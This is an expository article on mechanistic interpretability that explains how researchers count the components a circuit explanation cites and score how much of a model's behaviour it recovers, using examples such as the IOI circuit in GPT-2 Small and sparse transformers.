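# Measuring how much of a model an explanation needs to cite

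## What an explanation cites and what it leaves out

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how the parts inside a trained neural network produce its outputs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) compares it to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. An explanation usually concerns one behaviour. It names some parts of the network, describes what each does, and claims, often only by implication, that the rest of the network does not matter for that behaviour. The named components are the *cited part*, and the rest of the network is the *uncited part*. Researchers have several ways to measure how large the cited part is and how much of the behaviour it accounts for.

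### A model as a graph

Most language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage and colleagues call this running total the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a number called a logit for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

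A layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, so what the model computes about one word can affect what it predicts after another. MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) work on one position at a time and consist of many simple units called neurons. Much of this research uses GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in all. The heads in a layer work independently and the model adds their outputs together, so researchers can treat each head as a separate part.

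This structure makes it natural to draw the model as a *computational graph*, whose nodes are units of computation and whose edges are the connections between them. Every component adds its output to a shared total, so a head in the second layer can feed a head in the ninth directly, and the graph has edges between distant layers as well as neighbouring ones. The researcher decides how fine the graph is. A node might be an entire MLP layer, an attention head, a single neuron, or one head at one position in the text. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) uses a graph of GPT-2 Small with about 32,000 edges.

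A *circuit* is a subset of the nodes and edges that researchers cite to explain one behaviour. For instance, Conmy and colleagues' search algorithm kept 68 of the 32,000 edges as the circuit GPT-2 Small uses to continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17.

Heads and neurons are units of the model's architecture, and they often don't correspond to units of meaning. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) discusses this problem at length. Many researchers therefore prefer to work with *features*. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature as a property of the input that a person can understand and that the model's activations encode. For the token "dog", the features might include "animal" or "pet". A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE)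 is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. These features can then replace neurons as the nodes of the graph.

Researchers test whether a node matters by *ablating* it. They replace its activation with a value that carries no information about the current input, such as zero or an average over many inputs, then run the rest of the model and check whether the output changes. Ablating the whole uncited part at once tests whether the cited part can produce the behaviour on its own.

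### Mary, John and the logit difference

The most familiar circuit in this literature is the one that *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes for *indirect object identification* (IOI) in GPT-2 Small. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary" and a plausible wrong answer is "John". A short procedure solves the task: list the names, remove any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. The paper argues that GPT-2 Small does roughly this with 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" has occurred before, others use that signal to turn attention away from "John", and others, called Name Mover Heads, copy the remaining name to the output.

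Their main score for the behaviour is the *logit difference*, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. GPT-2 Small averages 3.56 across 100,000 prompts. A difference of 3.5 corresponds to odds of about 33 to 1 for the right name (*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, 2023). The model gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on 99.3% of prompts, but the right name's average probability is only 49% because the model also gives weight to words that are neither name. The logit difference doesn't depend on those other words. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider this an advantage because a component that raises both names' logits equally affects whether a name comes next but not which name it will be.

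Two other scores appear throughout the field:

- The *loss* on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and its unit is the nat. A probability of 0.49 means a loss of 0.71 nats, and certainty means a loss of zero.
- The *KL divergence* compares the full list of next-token probabilities before and after the ablation. If the intact model gives token *i* the probability *p<sub>i</sub>* and the ablated model gives it *q<sub>i</sub>*, the divergence is the sum over all tokens of *p<sub>i</sub>* log(*p<sub>i</sub>*/*q<sub>i</sub>*). It is zero only when the two lists agree, so it penalises any departure from the original model, including an improvement. The price, as Heimersheim and Nanda note, is that it also registers variation that nobody set out to explain.

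Whatever the score, one can ask what share of it survives when only the cited part works normally. Write *F*(*M*) for the average score of the full model, *F*(*C*) for the score with everything outside the circuit *C* ablated, and *F*(∅) for the score with everything ablated. Then

recovery = (*F*(*C*) − *F*(∅)) / (*F*(*M*) − *F*(∅)).

Wang and colleagues' circuit came within 0.46 of the full model's score of 3.56, which they report as 87% of its performance. They divide by the full model's score, which in effect sets the baseline to zero. But the circuit's 26 heads reached 87% with all the MLPs still running. In a separate experiment, the model could not do the task at all when Wang and colleagues knocked out every MLP after the first layer.

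### Two explanations that are always available

Any behaviour of any model has two explanations that require no research. One cites the whole model, which leaves nothing to ablate, so recovery is 100% whatever score is used, but we learn nothing about how the behaviour arises. The other cites nothing, so it is as short as possible and its recovery is zero by definition.

A measure that tracks only recovery ranks an explanation that cites the whole model highest, while one that tracks only size favours an explanation that cites nothing. A useful measure therefore needs both size and fidelity, meaning how well the cited part reproduces the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest treating the two as a frontier, and they consider recovering 80% of performance with 1% of the components more impressive than recovering 90% with 10%. Most people would probably agree, but that judgement depends on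 how many extra components they think a further point of recovery is worth.

Circuits found in real models can grow some way towards including the whole model. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) studies how language models pick up a task from examples in the prompt. A set of 79 heads kept about 60% of the margin by which the model favoured the right label. The final set had 189 heads, and with only those heads working, the margin on one kind of prompt was 0.89, compared with 0.55 for the intact model. A circuit that outperforms the model is not reproducing what the model does. Heimersheim and Nanda describe one way this can happen. Some heads consistently push against the right answer (Wang and colleagues found two in the IOI task), so an explanation that omits them can score higher.

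### Recovery, completeness, minimality and faithfulness

An explanation with high recovery can still fail in several ways, and a toy model with four components is enough to distinguish them. Suppose that, on IOI prompts, components A and B each identify the correct name independently. Component C passes the name to the output, adding 4 to the logit difference, if it receives a signal from either A or B. Component D tracks punctuation and has no effect on names. The logit difference is 4 in the intact model and 0 when every component is ablated.

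| Cited part | Recovery | Complete? | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0% | no | yes, trivially |
| A, C | 100% | no | yes |
| A, B, C | 100% | yes | yes |
| A, B, C, D | 100% | yes | no |

*Completeness* means that the cited part includes everything the model uses for the behaviour, including backups. Citing A and C gives full recovery even though it omits B, because A is enough when B is ablated. Only ablating A reveals the omission. The explanation implies that the behaviour should collapse, but the real model still scores 4 because of B. Wang and colleagues use a similar example to motivate their completeness test, and they found such backups in GPT-2 Small. When they knocked out all the Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying.

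*Minimality* means that the cited part contains nothing unnecessary. D is plainly unnecessary. B is harder to judge, because dropping it from the set A, B, C leaves recovery at 100%, which makes it look unnecessary too. Wang and colleagues therefore test whether a component matters after *some* set of other components has been removed. Once A is ablated, removing B lowers the score by all 4 points. Checking components one at a time can also miss unnecessary ones, because, as *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out, several components may be removable together even when none is removable alone. If the toy model also had one component that raises the score by 2 and another that lowers it by 2, removing either one would change the score, but removing both would leave it at 4.

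*Faithfulness* is whether the cited parts do what the explanation says they do, and a list of parts cannot establish it. Suppose someone cites A, B and C and adds that A and B find the name that occurs only once. In fact, both pick the first name in the sentence, which happens to be the right one in every test prompt. The explanation is false even though the cited part is complete and minimal and its recovery is 100%. It will fail on any prompt that puts the names in the other order. Wang and colleagues' prompts use both orders, which rules out this shortcut, but a set of test prompts can only rule out shortcuts that its designers thought to test for.

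Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make the same distinction in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. An explanation has *behavioural* faithfulness if it yields the same outputs as the model, and *explanatory* faithfulness if its intermediate steps also match the model's. Recovery is direct evidence of behavioural faithfulness but only indirect evidence of explanatory faithfulness.

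The literature does not use these words consistently. Many papers, including Wang and colleagues', use "faithfulness" for something close to recovery. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) and *Sparse Transformer* (2026) give "completeness" a second meaning: the performance that remains after ablating the circuit itself, so a perfect circuit scores 0. The set A, C in the toy model is perfect by that definition because nothing reaches the output without C, but Wang and colleagues' test would reject the set for leaving out B.

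### Who needs the rest to be irrelevant

Proponents of this research want explanations for practical purposes. Sharkey and colleagues list monitoring and auditing AI systems, predicting what they will do, and gaining assurance about their behaviour. Barez (2026), in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, proposes a system that would let experts in a field such as medicine question a model's behaviour, receive an explanation in their own terms and order a correction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, points to assessments in which the law requires decisions to be explainable.

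An explanation saves an auditor work mainly by implying that the uncited parts of the model can be ignored. An auditor who accepts that 26 heads in GPT-2 Small produce a behaviour can skip the other 118. If the explanation is wrong, what the auditor is looking for may be in the heads they skipped.

A commenter on Lee Sharkey's research agenda *Sparsify* (2024) argued that a full explanation of a network could hardly be much smaller than the network itself. The commenter estimated that a 10-terabyte model would need a manual of about 10 terabytes, or some 10 million books the length of *Moby-Dick*, though human concepts might shorten that by a factor of 100. Sharkey found the estimate reasonable but said that not every purpose needs a full explanation. He suggested that auditing a model for deception might only require identifying the deception circuits and detecting when they are active,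 which could mean explaining 0.0001% of the network. Interpretability methods that stay reliable when a model trains against them might require explaining nearly all of it.

Both percentages are illustrations, and nobody has measured either. Sharkey seems right that how much one must explain depends on the use. But the small audit still relies on a claim about the whole network, because watching the known deception circuits is only sufficient if there are no others. A narrow purpose therefore reduces how much an auditor has to read much more than it reduces the work of showing that nothing relevant is missing.

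Recent statements of the field's goals show the same disagreement. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) defends the aim of fully understanding how networks work and sees progress in circuits that are becoming simpler while staying rigorously faithful. A commenter on the post objected that no person could hold all the detail that an AI system takes in from the world. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reports in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it has given up ambitious reverse engineering to work on specific safety problems, and that it measures progress with proxy tasks. Such a team can succeed without knowing what fraction of a model it has explained, whereas researchers pursuing Gao's aim need some way to tell how close they are to full understanding.

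## Counting components

The simplest measure of an explanation's size is the number of parts it cites, such as 26 attention heads or 68 edges. This number depends on what counts as one part, which researchers decide when they define the model's computational graph, before they look for a circuit.

### How many parts GPT-2 Small has

The usual graph of GPT-2 Small has 156 nodes, one for each of its 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) counts 32,491 edges among these nodes and the model's input and output.

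Most of the edges arise because a head has three inputs. It computes a *query* from one, a *key* at each position from another, and a *value* at each position from the third. It compares the query with the keys and copies the values from positions that match. An earlier component can affect one of these inputs without affecting the others, so researchers draw three edges from it to the head. Twelve layers form 66 pairs of an earlier and a later layer, and each pair of layers has 144 pairs of heads, so drawing three edges per pair of heads gives 28,512 edges. Drawing one edge instead of three would reduce the total for the whole graph from 32,491 to 11,611 without changing the model.

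*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) uses a finer graph, with a separate copy of every component at every token position. In this graph, GPT-2 Small has about 593,000 edges on a typical IOI prompt, and more on a longer one. Llama-3-8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion weights, has about 25.7 million. Counting individual weights instead of edges gives more than 100 million for GPT-2 Small.

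Percentages don't remove the problem. As Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, point out, the number of edges grows with the square of the number of nodes. A circuit that keeps one node in ten, and every edge between those nodes, therefore keeps only about one edge in a hundred. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, extracted IOI circuits from GPT-2 Small by deleting weights, by deleting edges and by deleting both:

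| What the search deletes | Weights kept | Nodes kept | Edges kept | Accuracy of the circuit alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| weights | 1.87% | 93.6% | 100% | 98.4% |
| edges | 100% | 19.0% | 2.97% | 100% |
| both | 1.79% | 17.3% | 2.03% | 100% |

The circuit in the top row is either 2% of the model or all of it, depending on the column. The percentage also depends on what is counted in the circuit that *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports for IOI in Llama 3.2 1B. In the first eight layers, that circuit keeps six of the eight MLPs (75%), but only 19% of the MLPs' neurons and 2 of the 256 attention heads.

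A coarse unit gives a short list but leaves more to explain about each item. "Head 9 copies the name" is one item, but a head contains many thousands of weights, some of which may do other work. If the nodes are SAE features instead, each item is easier to describe but the list is much longer. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, note that an earlier method built on SAE features could explain behaviours only with thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges. A circuit of 26 heads is not obviously a smaller explanation, because heads and SAE features are different units.

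### Twelve nodes and nine edges

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI try to explain models using short lists of fine-grained units. They train small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

Their nodes are close to the smallest pieces a transformer has. A node is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head (one number in its query, key or value vector), or a read from or write to a single channel of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight that connects two nodes. A neuron that reads one residual channel and writes to another therefore counts as three nodes and two edges. These definitions would be unworkable in an ordinary dense model, where nearly every weight is nonzero and a neuron has edges to nearly all residual channels.

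For each of 20 small tasks, a search looks for the smallest set of nodes that brings the loss down to 0.15 while every other node stays fixed at its average activation. One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit works in two steps:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP respond to the opening mark. One, the "quote detector", is positive for single and double marks alike. The other, the "quote type classifier", is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
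2. A later attention head uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. Its query at the last token is a positive constant, so it attends to the opening mark and copies the type to the place where the model must predict the closing one.

The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it does the task almost perfectly. The description above mentions only four components: two neurons, a query-key channel and a value channel. The node count is higher largely because Gao and colleagues count reads from and writes to the residual stream separately. They also count a query and its matching key as two nodes, which they say they should have tied together.

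Gao and colleagues also report that the four components have 41 edges connecting them to the rest of the network, and that the circuit uses 9 of those. The other 32 are real weights, but the explanation leaves them out because this task doesn't need them. Someone who came across the four components without knowing the task would have to examine all 41. Gao and colleagues think that is few enough for a person to work out the circuit from its weights alone. They are less hopeful about a circuit that tracks whether a Python variable holds a set or a string. Its seven attention channels have 100 edges to the rest of the network.

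This count of surrounding edges seems more informative than the 12 and the 9 for judging whether a circuit is separate from the rest of the model. Choosing a narrower task can always make the cited part smaller, but it can't reduce the number of other connections that the cited components have. Gao and colleagues' main measure, however, is the average number of edges inside the circuits, and they use counts of that kind to show that sparse models have circuits roughly 16 times smaller than those of comparable dense models.

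### Merging and rescaling

Another task from Gao and colleagues shows how a count can fall without any change in the model. The model has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. The token for an open bracket activates a detector. An attention head averages the detector's activation over all the text so far and writes the result to residual channel 1249 as a measure of nesting depth. A head two layers later turns the depth into a yes or no. The researchers draw this as 7 nodes and 4 edges.

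They produced the short description partly by hand, making changes that their search cannot make. The attention layer after the averaging head also writes to channel 1249, in close proportion to what the averaging head has already written. They deleted the later contribution and scaled up the earlier one to compensate. They treated the final MLP similarly, since removing it hurts the model's performance on the task unless the channel it reads is rescaled. The short description thus leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons. The six channels it keeps have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the omitted components have another 1,217.

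Merging nodes can be harmless, since two nodes that always carry the same signal are arguably one part. But it can also hide *superposition*, in which a network stores more quantities than it has components by spreading each quantity across several components. Suppose one node carries *d* + *e* and another carries *d* − *e*, where *d* is the nesting depth and *e* is something unrelated that is always zero in the test prompts. A later node adds them to get 2*d*. On the test prompts, deleting the second node and doubling the first gives the same result. On text where *e* is not zero, it gives 2*d* + 2*e*, which is wrong. An explanation that counts the pair as a single depth node therefore misses *e*.

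Gao and colleagues checked for this danger on general Python code as well as on the task. Deleting the later layer's write to channel 1249 raised the loss by 0.004 nats per token, while replacing it with a rescaled copy of the earlier write raised it by only 0.0007. They conclude that the later write is redundant, which is probably mostly right, although about a sixth of its effect remains unexplained. The short account also led to a correct prediction. Because the head averages over all the text, a very long list should dilute the depth signal, and the full, unpruned model did fail to close long nested lists properly.

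The explanation looks good, but its count of 4 edges is not comparable with a count from pruning alone, because a researcher who is also allowed to merge and rescale can nearly always reach a lower number. The count also gives channel 1249 the same weight as a simple on-off detector, although an explanation has to account for the channel's different values outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested list.

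### Four grades of minimality

Whatever the unit, a count means little if the circuit contains padding. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Itamar Hadad, Guy Katz and Shahaf Bassan, distinguishes four grades of minimality. All of them presuppose a pass mark, for instance that the circuit's KL divergence from the model stays below some threshold. A circuit that passes is

- *quasi-minimal* if it has at least one component whose removal makes it fail;
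- *locally minimal* if the removal of any single component makes it fail;
- *subset-minimal* if the removal of any group of components makes it fail;
- *cardinally minimal* if no passing circuit in the model has fewer components.

Their toy network shows how the grades differ. It has two inputs, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, each 0 or 1, and six nodes. The network outputs the exclusive or (XOR) of the nodes' outputs, which is 1 when an odd number of nodes output 1. Node *v*<sub>1</sub> outputs *x*<sub>2</sub>, nodes *v*<sub>2</sub> and *v*<sub>3</sub> both output *x*<sub>1</sub>, nodes *v*<sub>4</sub> and *v*<sub>5</sub> both output *x*<sub>1</sub> XOR *x*<sub>2</sub>, and *v*<sub>6</sub> always outputs 0. Identical pairs cancel, so the network outputs *x*<sub>2</sub>. A circuit passes if it outputs *x*<sub>2</sub> for every combination of inputs.

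| Circuit | Highest grade | What keeps it from the next grade |
|---|---|---|
| all six nodes | quasi-minimal | *v*<sub>6</sub> can go |
| *v*<sub>1</sub>, *v*<sub>2</sub>, *v*<sub>3</sub> | locally minimal | *v*<sub>2</sub> and *v*<sub>3</sub> can go together |
| *v*<sub>2</sub>, *v*<sub>4</sub> | subset-minimal | *v*<sub>1</sub> does the job alone |
| *v*<sub>1</sub> | cardinally minimal | |

The last two circuits share no nodes. One passes *x*<sub>2</sub> straight through, and the other recovers it by cancelling *x*<sub>1</sub>. A researcher who found *v*<sub>2</sub> and *v*<sub>4</sub> could remove nothing further and would have no hint that a circuit half the size existed or that it worked differently.

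The choice of unit also affects whether a circuit counts as minimal. Niels and Iván, in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, describe a model in which one node does the whole task while two others always output +1 and −1. The two constants cancel out, but removing only one changes the result, so a test that removes one node at a time counts both as necessary. If the two constants are drawn as a single node, the test shows that it can be removed. The padded circuit therefore passes as minimal only on the finer graph, although one would expect smaller units to make padding easier to find. Niels and Iván suggest testing every subset of nodes, but this quickly becomes impossible, since even 156 nodes have about 9 × 10<sup>46</sup> subsets.

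### The difficulty of finding the smallest circuit

There is probably no fast way to find the smallest circuit in general. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) study the problem for multi-layer perceptrons, with single neurons as the units. They ask whether a network has a circuit of at most *u* neurons that gives the same output as the full network on one given input. This is NP-hard even for shallow networks, which means that no algorithm can answer it quickly for every network unless P = NP. For many versions of the problem, they also rule out fast algorithms that guarantee a circuit close to the smallest size. If the circuit must match the network on all possible inputs, the problem can be harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit requires showing that it doesn't fail on any input.

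These are worst-case results, and trained networks may be easier. Still, when researchers report the "smallest" circuit for a task, they nearly always mean the smallest one their search found, and its size is only an upper bound on the minimum.

Circuits that meet the weaker grades take much less computation to find. Adolfi and colleagues show that finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes a number of checks proportional to the logarithm of the network's size. The full network passes and the empty one normally fails, so if one removes components in a fixed order, some single removal turns a pass into a failure. Repeatedly halving the search range finds such a removal. Finding a locally minimal circuit takes up to the square of the network's size in checks, because the search must go through the remaining components again after each removal. For a graph of 32,491 edges, a quasi-minimal circuit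 takes about 15 checks and a locally minimal one as many as a billion.

Hadad and colleagues showed how to get subset-minimality by checking each component only once. Their method works if the pass mark is *monotonic*, meaning that adding components to a passing circuit never makes it fail. Ordinary pass marks lack this property. In the toy network, for example, *v*<sub>1</sub> passes but *v*<sub>1</sub> with *v*<sub>2</sub> does not. They therefore use a stricter requirement, that the circuit stay close to the model for every input in a continuous region around the test inputs, and for every set of values that the uncited part could take as the input varies over a region at least as large. Under a further technical condition on those values, this requirement is monotonic. A program called a neural network verifier can prove that a circuit meets it, whereas ordinary testing would only try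 a sample of cases.

They also have a method for cardinal minimality. A *blocking set* is a group of components such that every passing circuit must include at least one of them. The smallest collection that contains a member of every blocking set is a smallest circuit. Finding all the blocking sets usually takes too much computation, but even the small ones give a lower bound on the circuit's size. In experiments with blocking sets of up to three components, some circuits from the single-pass search matched this bound, which proves that they were as small as possible.

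The experiments used small image classifiers. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a search that tested circuits only on sampled inputs took about a third of a second and found circuits averaging 12.6 neurons. Only 19% of them stayed within tolerance throughout the region around the inputs. When the search required a proof at every step, it took about ten minutes and the circuits averaged 15.8 neurons, but all of them stayed within tolerance. The lower average therefore came mostly from circuits that fail on inputs very close to the ones tested. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models, so these guarantees are not yet available for large language models.

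### One prompt or a whole task

A circuit for a single prompt needs only the components that matter for that prompt, so it can be very small, but it supports a much narrower claim than a circuit for the whole behaviour. If each of 100 prompts has its own circuit of 10 nodes, the behaviour as a whole may involve anywhere from 10 to 1,000 nodes, and the average circuit size of 10 doesn't determine the total.

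Gao and colleagues apply one circuit to all of a task's prompts and at all token positions, so a node used at five positions counts once rather than five times, as it would in a position-aware graph. They contrast their approach with attribution graphs, Anthropic's technique for tracing how features influence one another. They say that the general connections between features are noisy in that technique, and that clean circuits emerge only for one prompt at a time.

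Prompt variety matters even for a task circuit. Much work on IOI uses a single sentence template with different names. Bhaskar and colleagues compared search methods on one template and on 30. The methods differed more on 30 templates, where the next-best method's circuits had 2.65 times as many edges as theirs at equal fidelity to the model. They also extracted two circuits for evaluating Boolean expressions from CodeLlama-13B, one using prompts that give instructions and one using prompts that give worked examples. Each circuit kept about 0.04% of the model's 3.88 million edges, or some 1,500, and the two shared 62.7% of the smaller circuit's edges. Each worked fairly well on the other's prompts. It isn't obvious whether this model has one circuit for Boolean expressions or two, and the edge count depends on which is right.

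One can also count connections without limiting the count to a single prompt or task. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) applies a statistical test to the 28,512 possible head-to-head edges in GPT-2 Small and selects 1,051. The selected edges are an estimate of which heads communicate at all, and a circuit for a particular behaviour might use only a few of them.

### What the search keeps

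The extraction method also affects which components an explanation needs to cite. In the task about sets and strings, Gao and colleagues use pairs of prompts that differ only in how the code first defines a variable. To finish the task, the model has to find the variable's name again, and some components copy that name forward. One common form of ablation replaces a node's activation with its value on the other prompt of the pair. Because the name is the same in both prompts, this leaves the name-copying components effectively intact, and the circuit can omit them. Replacing activations with an average over general Python code erases the name, so the circuit must include those components. Gao and colleagues found that the paired method made good scores much easier to get but produced less satisfying circuits.

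Sometimes the count depends on how one writes a circuit down. Hanna, Liu and Variengien found a circuit by hand for continuing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", and Conmy and colleagues translated it into their own graph. The original circuit included all the earlier connections into the queries of certain heads. These would have made up more than half of the edges in the graph, so Conmy and colleagues kept only the ones from early MLPs and counted 262 edges. Including all of them would also have been reasonable, and would have more than doubled the count.

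Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, tested such choices systematically on small transformers that predict the next step of a logical proof. From the same trained models, they extracted a compact core of only attention outputs and neurons, a wider graph that added the surrounding reads and writes, and a graph pruned to a fixed loss. In the last two, both wider than the core, merging each head's query and key nodes instead of keeping them apart changed the share of nodes kept by at most 2.4 percentage points on average and did not change which training conditions gave larger circuits.

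The way ties are broken can change which heads rank as the most used in a circuit. Sheng and Fu compared the ten most-used heads in the circuits of a dense model and a sparse one, and found an overlap of 0.67, where 1 means identical sets. But many heads had equal scores, and the program had ranked tied heads in the order it listed them. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03. They recommend that reports of a circuit state the extraction rule, the loss threshold, the treatment of ties and whether queries and keys are separate nodes, and that they compare any overlap with the overlap expected by chance.

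## Scoring what the cited part recovers

A component count doesn't show whether the cited components can produce the behaviour. Recovery measures this on a scale that runs from a baseline to the full model:

recovery = (score with only the cited part − baseline) / (score of the full model − baseline).

The formula doesn't specify the baseline, the score, the order in which one averages over prompts, or the values that replace the uncited activations. Two researchers who choose these differently can report very different percentages for the same circuit in the same model.

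### The baseline

Suppose a language model's loss is 3.0 nats per token and rises to 3.3 when only the cited part works normally. The formula still works for loss, where lower is better, because the numerator and the denominator both change sign.

| Baseline loss | Calculation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8.7 / 9.0 | 96.7% |
| 7 | 3.7 / 4.0 | 92.5% |
| 3.6 | 0.3 / 0.6 | 50% |

The explanation costs the same 0.3 nats in every row. Rewriting the formula shows why the percentages differ:

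recovery = 1 − (loss with only the cited part − loss of the full model) / (baseline loss − loss of the full model).

The baseline appears only in the denominator, so a worse baseline brings any explanation closer to 100%. A model that gave equal probability to each of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8, so a baseline of 12 is worse than random guessing. A baseline of 3.6, which could be the loss of a smaller language model, is much harder to beat.

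Redwood Research's *Causal scrubbing* (2022) uses a baseline that is worse than an uninformed guess. Redwood, an AI safety laboratory, shuffles the correct answers among the model's outputs and counts the resulting loss as zero recovery. Suppose a model chooses between two equally common answers and is always right, with 99% confidence. Its loss is 0.01 nats. After shuffling, it is wrong half the time, with a loss of 4.6 nats per mistake, so the baseline is 2.31. Answering "50–50" every time has a loss of 0.69 and would therefore score 70%, although it uses no information about the input. Redwood chose this baseline because it wants to explain why the model makes its guesses, including the confident ones. It also warns that the percentage "is not very meaningful as a fraction" and is mainly useful for comparing hypotheses.

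For circuits, the baseline is often the model's score on an altered prompt, as in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), so the measured recovery depends on how the prompt is altered. Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit has a logit difference of about 3.10, compared with 3.56 for GPT-2 Small. If the altered prompts contain unrelated names, the baseline is close to zero and the circuit recovers 87%. If they swap the roles of the two names, the model should favour the wrong name about as strongly as it favoured the right one, so the baseline is about −3.56 and the circuit recovers 94%.

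### Loss recovered by sparse autoencoders

Papers on SAEs usually report recovery as "loss recovered". Researchers replace an activation with the SAE's reconstruction of it, run the later layers, and measure the loss. The baseline is the loss when they replace the same activation with zeros. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) notes that, by this definition, an SAE scores 0% if it always outputs zero and 100% if it reconstructs its input perfectly. *SAEBench* (2025) gives the same formula, and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses it.

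Zeroing the residual stream is a very weak baseline because it erases everything the model has computed so far, including the identity of the current word. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that even a very poor explanation can score well against this baseline. Their 16-million-feature SAE, which reconstructed GPT-4's activations, recovered 98.2% of the loss, but GPT-4 with the SAE inserted predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

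The two figures are compatible. For example, if zeroing the stream raised the loss by 10 nats, the missing 1.8% would be 0.18 nats per token, and lowering the loss by that much late in training takes a great deal of compute.

The baseline also makes it hard to compare SAEs at different places in a model. Zeroing the output of one MLP leaves the rest of the residual stream intact, so it usually raises the loss far less than zeroing the whole stream. The score for an SAE on that MLP therefore has a smaller denominator, and a 0.1 nat increase in loss lowers it more. The raw increase in loss doesn't have this problem, and a paper that reports it alongside the percentage lets readers apply whatever baseline they prefer.

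### The score and the order of averaging

A circuit's recovery also depends on the metric. On an IOI prompt, for example, the full model might have a logit difference of 3.56 and the circuit 1.78. Recovery by logit difference is then 50%, with a baseline of zero. Between the two names, the model gives the right one a probability of 97% and the circuit gives it 86%, so recovery by probability is 75%, with a baseline of 50%. Both rank the right name first, so recovery by accuracy is 100%.

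Researchers may also adjust the circuit's output before scoring it. Studying weight-sparse transformers, Gao and colleagues found that pruned circuits were often badly calibrated, meaning that their probabilities were systematically too high or too low. They therefore fitted a scale and a shift to each circuit's final logits before measuring its loss. They say it is unclear whether this is principled in general. The adjustment helps a circuit reach a target loss, so a circuit scored without it would probably need more nodes.

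Most tasks have many prompts, so one can average the scores first and then take the ratio, or take a ratio for each prompt and average those. Write *c<sub>i</sub>* for the circuit's logit difference on prompt *i* and *m<sub>i</sub>* for the full model's, with a baseline of zero. The two calculations are

average(*c<sub>i</sub>*) / average(*m<sub>i</sub>*) and average(*c<sub>i</sub>* / *m<sub>i</sub>*).

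Suppose the model scores 4 on one prompt and the circuit scores 3. On a second prompt, the model scores 0.1, close to a tie, and the circuit scores 1. Averaging the scores before dividing gives 2/2.05, or 98%. Averaging the ratios gives the mean of 75% and 1,000%, or 538%. Neither percentage shows that the circuit misses the model's score by 1 on the first prompt and 0.9 on the second.

Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts before calculating the IOI circuit's recovery. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) calculated recovery for each prompt and then averaged. Their averages were substantially higher, and recovery on a few prompts reached tens of thousands of percent. Even within the middle half of the prompts, recovery varied by up to 50 percentage points. They concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but fails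 to match it on many individual prompts, and they recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

### Scores above 100% and below zero

Recovery exceeds 100% when the cited part scores better than the full model, usually because the explanation omits components that lower the full model's score. It falls below zero when the cited part does worse than the baseline, for example when a circuit favours the wrong name. Some scores rule out one of these results. For example, recovery measured by KL divergence from the full model never exceeds 100%, because the divergence can't go below zero and the full model's divergence from itself is exactly zero.

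In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) studied sentences with a temporary ambiguity. In "After the politician signed the bill", for example, "the bill" could be what the politician signed or the subject of the next clause. The first reading calls for a comma next, and the second for a word like "was". They looked for the SAE features that shift a small model, Pythia-70m, between the two continuations. A circuit of 65 features had an extreme recovery of 348%. For a similar ambiguity, in "The guitarist knew the song", a circuit of 155 features had a recovery of 20%.

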